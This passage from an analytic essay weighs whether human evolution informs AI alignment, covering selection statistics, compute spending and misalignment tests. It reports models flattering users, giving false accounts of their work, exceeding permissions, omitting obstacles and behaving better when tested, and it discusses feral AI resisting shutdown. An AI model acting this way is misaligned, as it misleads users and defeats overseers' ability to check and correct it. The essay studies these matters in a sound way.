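A research team that reads the results of 1,000 runs also learns far more than ten bits. Suppose a model keeps failing mathematics problems, and a researcher who reads its answers finds that most are correct but that the grader rejects any answer without a box around it. She fixes the grader, and the next run does much better. She may have read only three runs, and choosing the best of three would have conveyed 1.6 bits. But the answers contained thousands of bits, and she knew enough about graders to recognize which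 ones mattered.

That extra information doesn't come from selection, because the researcher created a variant that none of the three runs contained. In the Price equation, her change belongs to the transmission term. The more of a laboratory's progress comes from such repairs, the better Byrnes's word "design" describes it.

But redesign helps less with motives, because a researcher usually can't tell from a transcript what a model's motives are. So redesign can provide many bits of information about performance, while choosing between motives still depends on the few bits that tests provide.

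### Where the computing power goes

Pope doubted that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as its final training run, but later evidence suggests a different split. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had spent its 2024 computing budget. It put research and development at about $5 billion, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. It estimated that the final training runs of the released models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, would have cost about half a billion dollars in total.

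In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

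The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released, so not all of it went to searching for a better recipe. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Budgets have also grown since then, and the division may have changed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on computing in 2026.

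Final runs took a small part of the budget at all three companies, so Pope's guess about GPT-4 looks wrong as a description of how they have worked since OpenAI released that model in 2023. This evidence doesn't directly test the guess about GPT-4 itself, because it comes from after the release.

Pope's larger argument still holds, because it was about the much bigger imbalance between natural selection and lifetime learning, most of which used to be lost at death. The split in spending doesn't measure the same ratio, because an experiment is a training run, and most of the money spent on it goes to gradient descent. But the split does indicate how much learning a company discards. If OpenAI could have carried everything from its other work into its final runs, those runs would have drawn on about ten times as much computing. For MiniMax, the factor is between four and five. Both factors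 are far smaller than the 100,000 in Pope's rough estimate of how much faster human culture changed than genes.

### Selecting the wrong model

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and companies advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few favoured companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the one that did best. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such scores, people prefer a model with a 50-point lead about 57 per cent of the time.

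Part of such a gain is luck, since the winner is more likely than the others to have met generous voters. Animal breeders have a formula for a similar problem:

$$R=h^2S,$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, $h^2$ is the share of the variation that passes to offspring, and $R$ is the improvement in the next generation. A farmer who breeds from cows that gave more milk only because they had better pasture gets no improvement. If half the variation among the 20 scores came from chance in the voting, only 25 of the 50 points would be a real difference between the models. Even those 25 points would measure what voters like in a short comparison, which may include charm and confidence as well as accuracy.

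OpenAI made a more serious mistake of this kind on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The fault began in the training loop, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, this weakened the influence of other reward signals. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

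The research loop then failed to reject the result. Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, had experts try the model, checked for safety problems, and compared the reactions of a sample of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. The automatic evaluations didn't detect the flattery. OpenAI had asked its expert testers to look at tone and style but hadn't explicitly mentioned flattery, though some reported that the model seemed slightly off. The results of the user comparison were positive, and the company launched the update.

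According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, that comparison measured how long people used the model and how they rated its answers. So it relied on much the same signal as the reward that had caused the problem. An outer loop can correct an inner one, as it did in DeepMind's Quake experiment, but only if its criterion doesn't have the same faults as the inner loop's. The testers' unease was evidence from a different source, but OpenAI gave the scores more weight. Public complaints eventually led to the correction that the research loop should have made.

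### Selecting on safety tests

Developers can also reject models that fail a safety test, and in the right conditions this works well even if the test is imperfect. Suppose 20 per cent of a laboratory's training runs produce a bad model. The test catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the good ones. The share of bad models among those that pass is then

$$\frac{0.20\times0.10}{0.20\times0.10+0.80\times0.95}=\frac{0.02}{0.78}\approx 0.026,$$

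or about 2.6 per cent. If a model fails, the developers discard it and start an independent run, and the figure stays the same however many runs they discard first.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that validating a model with a misalignment test differs in kind from training it to pass the test. He compares the two to ways of finding a French speaker. Stopping people in the street and asking them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will probably attract a passer-by who looked it up. Training is like the poster, because gradient descent may find it easier to turn a bad model that fails into a bad model that passes than into a good one.

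He admits that real developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, instead of drawing recipes at random. This makes their search a little more like training. The effect depends on what their adjustments do to bad runs. In the example, the test would catch 18 bad runs in every 100, while 2 more are bad in ways it can't detect. Suppose the developers adjust the method until the 18 no longer fail.

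| Effect of the adjustment on the 18 bad runs | Runs that pass | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| All 18 become good | 95.1% | 2.1% |
| 9 become good, and 9 stay bad but now pass | 95.6% | 11.5% |
| All 18 stay bad but now pass | 96.0% | 20.8% |

The three adjustments have almost the same pass rate, and the worst one has the highest, so the developers can't tell from the test which adjustment they have made. They need separate evidence, such as a second test that wasn't used to make the adjustments, or an explanation of why the bad runs went wrong.

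The calculation is also wrong when runs share a cause, even without any adjustment. Suppose 20 per cent of recipes produce only bad models, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the developers keep rerunning each recipe with new random seeds until a model passes, every recipe eventually produces one that does, and 20 per cent of the models they release are bad. To avoid this, they would have to treat repeated failures as evidence against the recipe. A commenter on MacDermott's essay made the related point that ideas for making AI safe probably tend to succeed or fail together.

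MacDermott concedes that filtering doesn't help much if good models are rare and tests are weak. If only 1 per cent of models are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes still has only a 2 per cent chance of being good. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the sharp line between training and testing. It points out that ordinary training objectives already correlate somewhat with good behaviour, and argues that developers should train on some indicators and hold others back. That seems right, but an indicator gives much weaker evidence once developers have trained on it.

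### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model it had planned to release in October, after its own safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

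The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a similar measure. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. That improvement may have caused part of the newer model's trouble, and Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within limits as difficult to find. Breeders often have this problem too, when selecting for one trait changes another that depends on the same genes.

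OpenAI discarded the release but kept some of what the model had learned. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This is like a breeder rejecting a dog and then breeding again from the same parents. The next model may well be free of the fault if it arose in the last stages of training, but later versions could inherit it if it lies in the base model.

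The 2.6 per cent calculation therefore doesn't apply to the next model, because it wouldn't be an independent run. It would share most of its training with the model that failed, and OpenAI would have adjusted the method in response. Keeping the base model is still reasonable, since pretraining is expensive and may not have caused the problem. But a pass by the next model would be weaker evidence than a pass from a fresh run, unless OpenAI also finds the cause of the failure.

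OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after rejecting the earlier version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the company's safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

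A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which lowers the share of bad models that the test catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* argues that a pass rate means little unless developers know that share. If the share caught fell from 90 to 60 per cent in the earlier example, the proportion of bad models among those that pass would rise from 2.6 to 9.5 per cent. The pass rate would also rise, from 78 to 84 per cent, so the models would look safer.

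## Do the two replies restore the evolution analogy?

Conclusions A, B and C don't follow even if both replies to Pope succeed, meaning that reinforcement learning selects among a model's behaviours and developers select among training recipes. Selection has also produced sheepdogs and seedless grapes, so a defender of the analogy has to show that AI development shares the features of human evolution that led to each conclusion.

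### Selection with a breeder in charge

Conclusion A is that a system selected for X need not want X. The human example is enough to prove that this can happen, so the replies add nothing to A as a claim about what is possible. They would add something if selection usually led to such a mismatch, but domestic animals are a reason to doubt that it does.

One writer has proposed selective breeding as a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. Breeders choose both the animals' environment and the traits to keep, much as developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Seeing a human face also raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

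The same writer imagines dogs that become far more intelligent than people but keep their present tastes. They might replace their owners with new ones designed to love dogs and play with them more than any human does. Breeders wanted animals that would serve human interests but got animals that enjoy human company. The difference hardly matters as long as dogs depend on people, so breeding is a milder case than that of humans, but still an instance of A.

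Gradient descent is more precise than breeding, and a language model can learn a concept as complicated as "what people want from a companion", which a dog's genome can't encode. The writer grants that understanding the concept doesn't guarantee caring about it. Developers control the reward they write down but not always the behavior it rewards, so the writer's claim that they have complete control over what they reward is too strong. OpenAI didn't intend to reward flattery when it added users' ratings, and nobody puts a wrong test into a programming problem on purpose.

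Hendrycks expects AI systems to evolve selfishness and a drive for dominance because the most selfish ones will survive and spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer him. They accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they place it far from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. A cell makes at most about 0.3 lasting errors, on average, each time it copies a human genome. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation in AI will come from copying errors like these or from designers, who can make large changes at once. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors, so an AI system can inherit from several lineages, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents.

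The difference Boudry and Friederich stress most is foresight. According to a summary of *The Selfish Machine* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Darwin began with "methodical selection" by breeders before turning to natural selection. Breeders can favour docility, and so can AI companies. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between companies isn't blind selection, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky.

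This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it does not affect conclusion A. A model can have the wrong motive, such as caring only about passing tests, without being selfish or dominant. Domestication also worked because breeders could observe the trait they wanted. A dog that bites strangers will probably do so in front of its breeder too, while a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

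Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", meaning they reproduce and compete without human supervision, selection would favour those that resist being switched off. The NESS (2026), a science blog, describes a paper in *PNAS* on the power and risks of AI systems that evolve. *The Selfish Machine* sets aside the separate argument from instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a capable system, evolved or not, reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that this argument "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled".

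### Did human evolution go wrong at all?

Jacob Cannell denies that it did. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures a species' evolutionary success roughly by how many copies of its genes exist. There are about 8 billion humans and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so by this measure humans have done tens of thousands of times better. If intelligence often led a species to stop reproducing, he argues, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out that way. He admits that we couldn't be here to ask the question if our own ancestors had died out, but other species could still have left such ruins.

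A commenter objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which does not always mean a larger population. Suppose a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to every member, even if the species then dies out. By this relative measure, many people are failures, because they could raise more children and choose not to. Another reader answered that a gene would score perfectly on this measure if it took over a population while shrinking it from a million to ten. Cannell thinks the dispute doesn't matter, because humans have not failed by any reasonable measure so far.

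The commenter is right about how selection works within a species, but Cannell's conclusion wouldn't be very reassuring even if he had used the right measure. He compares the success of human genes with AI that achieves humanity's goals. In the research loop, however, models and recipes survive by doing well on tests and in the market. A model that made its users dependent on it could spread to every phone in the world and count as a success by that standard. An AI system that succeeds only by the criterion that selected it should concern us more than the spread of human genes does, because nobody's interests depended on whether those genes became numerous.

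### Was fitness ever the target?

Conclusion B is that a selected system pursues correlates of X, which no longer correlate with X in new conditions. Two features of human evolution made this likely. First, our ancestors couldn't represent genetic fitness, so selection had to work through substitutes such as a taste for sugar. Second, conditions then changed faster than selection could adjust those substitutes.

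One critic disputes that selection was ever aimed at fitness, using the example of a breeder who selects moths for pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none, so the variant makes up 60 per cent of the copies. The breeder keeps the moths that look pale enough, which are all 36 with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none. If each of these moths contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the pale variant's share rises to 67.5 per cent. Each original pale copy has left 45 descendants on average and each dark copy 32.5, and these averages are the two variants' fitness. But the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

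In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. English peppered moths became darker when factories blackened their surroundings, and paler again when the pollution fell. The critic argues that humans likewise acquired separate desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, and that they mostly still pursue all three. Contraception was not a sudden break, since foragers had always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide. Farmers, by contrast, had more children because children were useful on a farm. An AI trained on a single unchanging criterion should therefore stay closer to it than humans stayed to fitness.

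A defender of the analogy accepted most of this biology but replied that the same drives can lead to very different actions. Curiosity, concern for others and fear of death are ancient, but they specify almost nothing about what to do. They couldn't lead anyone to eradicate a disease until people learned how diseases worked, and then smallpox was gone within a few generations. The critic answered that our ancestors would have understood the motive for eradicating smallpox and probably cheered. If an AI extended its motives to new situations in ways its developers could recognise and welcome, the developers would have little reason to complain.

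The critic's point about a constant criterion applies better to a single training run than to the research loop. Developers drop a benchmark once models have mastered it, and add a safety test after an incident. A recipe that lasts for years has therefore survived selection under several different criteria, much as the moths did. Still, a model that starts from random weights learns only under the rewards in its own run, so it need not inherit a mixture of old aims from the recipe's history.

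The other feature of the human case is that humans couldn't represent the criterion they were selected for. This is largely untrue of current AI. A pretrained language model can describe what its developers want and often guess how they will score its answers. The intended motive is therefore available from the start, but training won't necessarily strengthen it over other motives that earn the same reward.

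### A fresh learner in a new world

Conditions do change after AI training, but in Pope's view the human case is different because modern people are new learners with new training data. This difference separates human evolution from a single model's training run but makes it more like the research loop. When a laboratory reuses a recipe that produced a well-behaved model, it trains a new model with more computing power and different data. The new model may turn out differently for the same reason that modern people differ from their ancestors.

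Zvi Mowshowitz saw a similar implication in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He couldn't see why Pope's account should make anyone feel better if a system's aims depend heavily on the details of its training and developers keep changing those details while making the systems more capable. Pope called this reaction baffling, since he didn't know where else a system's aims could come from. Both points are reasonable. Developers can shape aims that come from training, but only if they know what each change will do.

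Pope thought that developers could usually cope with such changes. He listed eight techniques for aligning models and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no technique to fail catastrophically when combined with any of the advances. For example, a network that looks up documents while it writes might need new settings for training on human preferences, but developers could find them through ordinary engineering. He had not tested these combinations, and he urged researchers to do so. He was more worried about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values. He also made an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure.

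So the second reply restores a modest version of B, in which a recipe that worked before can produce different motives under new conditions. But developers have a great advantage over natural selection, because they can examine each new model before they release it.

B also has a version that hardly involves natural selection. One participant in the debate imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, then chooses sensible innate drives, such as pain to prevent injury and pleasure in sweet food. She tests the design, adjusts it and leaves.

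When Ev returns, people hold strong views about tattoos and the position of Jupiter. Some satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take a drug to reduce it. Ev represents the programmers, lifetime learning represents training, and her long absence represents a future in which AI systems act and invent technology without detailed human approval.

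This version uses lifetime learning, the comparison Pope prefers, so his objection to the evolution analogy doesn't defeat it. Ev runs a small research loop when she tests and adjusts her design, but the story would work almost as well if she got the design right the first time. The argument depends mostly on her absence. If she had come back every few years to retrain anyone whose interests surprised her, the result would have been quite different, at least until people learned to hide their interests from her.

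### How much does the human jump prove?

Conclusion C is that capability can jump once the learning inside a system outpaces the process that built it. Mowshowitz considers Pope's three conditions for such a jump far too strict. He argues that an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and that it only needs to be better at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger. Supervision can also be present but too weak. Natural selection supervises human culture, for example, because a religious order that forbids its members to have children can't grow through births. That check worked better when culture changed slowly, and more people now live in cultures with low birth rates.

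Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread the list. It described what would reproduce the human jump by the same mechanism, and he had never claimed that AI could go wrong in no other way. To explain why the mechanism matters, he put the argument in terms of probability. Let $J$ be the human jump, and let $G$ be the hypothesis that some general tendency makes inner learners leap ahead, in AI as well as in evolution. Bayes's rule gives

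$$P(G\mid J)=\frac{P(J\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(J\mid G)\,P(G)+P(J\mid \text{not }G)\,P(\text{not }G)}.$$

Suppose $G$ starts with a probability of 20 per cent and would make the human jump certain. If the jump has only a 1 per cent chance without $G$, observing it raises the probability of $G$ to 96 per cent. If the jump has a 50 per cent chance without $G$, the probability rises to 33 per cent. If the jump is certain either way, the probability stays at 20 per cent, and the human case is no evidence about $G$. Pope thinks this last scenario is close to the truth, because the jump was bound to follow once learning could accumulate through culture.

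Mowshowitz had asked readers to imagine a different history, in which civilization took millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. He argued that such a history would make us worry less about AI, so the real one should make us worry more. The inference is sound if that other history had a reasonable chance of happening. Pope considers it nearly impossible and said such a history would overturn almost all his ideas about how optimization works. Mowshowitz later agreed that if the human outcome was inevitable, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the outcome. He thinks they cite evolution because the mechanisms aren't obvious to most people beforehand.

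Pope and Mowshowitz had the same disagreement over an imaginary car company. In Pope's joke, the company's cars explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. He said that other carmakers could learn nothing from its record. Mowshowitz answered that if such a company had come to dominate the market, we would learn a good deal about how far to trust car companies.

Pope's rejoinder also addressed the second reply. He wrote that people often try to rescue the analogy by putting programmers in the place of evolution, and that this fails because programmers choose a learning algorithm for very different reasons from those that led natural selection to one. For conclusion C, his objection succeeds more simply, because his explanation of the human jump depends on an enormous loss of learning, and calling the research loop a selection process doesn't create that loss.

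### Rival histories of culture

The argument also depends on Pope being right about how the human jump happened. One critic pointed out that animals already had many ways to pass things on besides genes. Young animals copy their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, which might allow a great deal of learning by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that no species had taken advantage of them.

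The critic suggested that the limit may instead have been finding the right information to pass on. If a human ancestor could gain a 50 per cent advantage in fitness by repeating exactly the right 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, ancestors might have had plenty of capacity to pass on 128 bits for millions of years without anyone finding the right ones. The jump would then have come from a discovery, after which culture became a second evolutionary search through which people found fire, trade and much else.

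Another commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the older channels could carry much general knowledge about the world. The critic answered that language is the kind of discovery he had in mind, since it works more like a code than a wider channel. Capacity alone is hard to accept as an explanation of the timing, because *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but agriculture began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000.

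This objection weakens Pope's claim that the human jump is irrelevant, because that claim depends on knowing what caused the jump. The objection doesn't establish C, and the critic is also sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution. But he suspects that AI training may still have a large inefficiency to remove. For example, if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new chat, the model no longer knows it.

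### Long chains of thought

After reasoning models appeared, a commenter under Pope's post asked whether they had made the evolution analogy more plausible again. On a hard problem, such a model may write a very long chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Training rewards the result, and the model does a lot of reasoning between one update and the next. The commenter thought this came close to meeting Pope's three conditions.

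The reply pointed to two differences. Training can update the model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also doesn't start from nothing after each chain of thought, so it keeps whatever it learned about human values in pretraining.

GRPO illustrates the first difference because it reinforces the reasoning in a successful attempt along with the answer. A 10,000-token chain of thought also has 120,000 times fewer steps than the number of brain updates Pope counted in one human generation, and none of those steps changes the weights.

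Even so, reasoning models come closer to meeting Pope's third condition, a lack of outside supervision, than the models he wrote about in 2023. An outcome reward doesn't score the reasoning, and the training algorithm doesn't intervene during an attempt. The person who replied thought it a bad idea to train on the reasoning itself. They also expected developers to move away from readable reasoning, which would make supervision harder, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem.

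A closer match would be a model that kept notes from one task to the next and learned from them for months without changes to its weights. Its learning could then accumulate outside training, as culture accumulated outside the genome. But developers could still read or delete the notes, and natural selection involves no such direct control over culture.

### Faster progress without the analogy

Pope expects that AI could speed up its own development by contributing to research or gathering new training data. Mowshowitz thinks both are very similar to human culture, in which people work out how to teach others and create teaching material. He argues that progress could become orders of magnitude faster if many copies of a model could do research at the level of a human expert, and he would consider that a sharp enough turn.

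Pope answered that a sharp left turn requires both speed and a sudden increase in generality that breaks the methods developers used to align earlier systems. He sees little similarity between AI research by AI systems and human culture, because humans could never redesign their own brains.

He also considered how far a model can improve by training on its own best-scoring attempts. In chess it can improve a great deal, because the rules always determine who won. In most other fields, the scores eventually stop tracking real quality. Mowshowitz added that each new model would inherit the scorer's flaws and probably amplify them.

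The first reply therefore describes one way capability could grow quickly, and the second describes a loop that AI systems are starting to take over. Neither reply makes the human jump a guide to how fast AI will improve. Forecasters can learn more from whether automated research speeds up further research and how far reliable scoring extends beyond games and proofs.

### Does the analogy predict anything except doom?

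Under one sceptic's broader test, an analogy can be trusted to predict disaster only if it also helps to predict ordinary facts about machine learning. The sceptic couldn't think of any that the evolution analogy had predicted. It doesn't explain, for example, why one variant of gradient descent works better than another.

A defender answered with a list of matches, including these:

| In evolution | In AI training |
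|---|---|
| A species adapts to one niche and does badly outside it | A model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on others |
| A species in a new environment loses structures that it no longer uses | A model that trains on a second task often loses its ability at the first |
| Ordinary bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when there are no antibiotics | Models trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs usually do worse overall |
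| A middle range of mutation rates works best | A middle range of learning rates works best |

The sceptic replied that it is easy to find such matches after the fact. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the sceptic saw no counterpart in evolution. The defender suggested mutation rates, which are generally lower per DNA base in more complex organisms, so someone might have predicted that learning rates should fall as a model grows more complex. Neither of them knew of anyone who had. By contrast, researchers had borrowed ideas from the brain before knowing whether they would work, including a network design for recognising images and a method for replaying past experiences during training. The defender thought this comparison unfair, because the evolution analogy might predict general facts well without suggesting designs that anyone could publish.

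The sceptic also argued that evolution and gradient descent favour different solutions. A mutation's effect can take ten million steps in the body, as long as the steps use little energy, whereas gradient descent has to find computations that fit into a network's few layers. On this view, the fact that evolution produced brains that plan is a poor reason to look for a planner in a network's weights. Another participant guessed that planning would more likely appear in the software around the network. Reasoning models have since made the limit on layers less important, because they can use thousands of tokens to work through a long computation step by step.

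The first reply somewhat improves the analogy's predictive record. The mathematics of selection predicted that accuracy would roughly double in the experiment with Alice and Bob, and in the preliminary runs it did. But this prediction was about how common a behaviour would become among types the researchers had already put into the model. The argument for doom depends on predictions about which motives training will produce when nobody has supplied the alternatives, and the experiment gives no support to those.

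### What remains in dispute

With both replies, a defender of the analogy can still say that training and research select mainly by results, and that different motives often produce the same results. They can add that humans didn't adopt genetic fitness as their goal even after they understood it, so a model that understands its developers' goals may not adopt those goals.

A critic can accept all of this and still reply that nobody trained humans to care about fitness once they understood it, whereas developers can train a model after it has learned the relevant concepts and reward it for acting on them. The critic can add that the evidence that different motives can earn the same reward comes from experiments on networks, and that these results would be just as worrying if humans had never evolved.

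The defender's best answer is that developers can reward a model only for what they can observe. A person who understood fitness and wanted to please an examiner could talk about it convincingly while still planning to have no children. Training a model that already understands its developers' aims might make it share those aims, or might only make it better at appearing to. The human case can't settle which, because humans evolved before anyone understood fitness.
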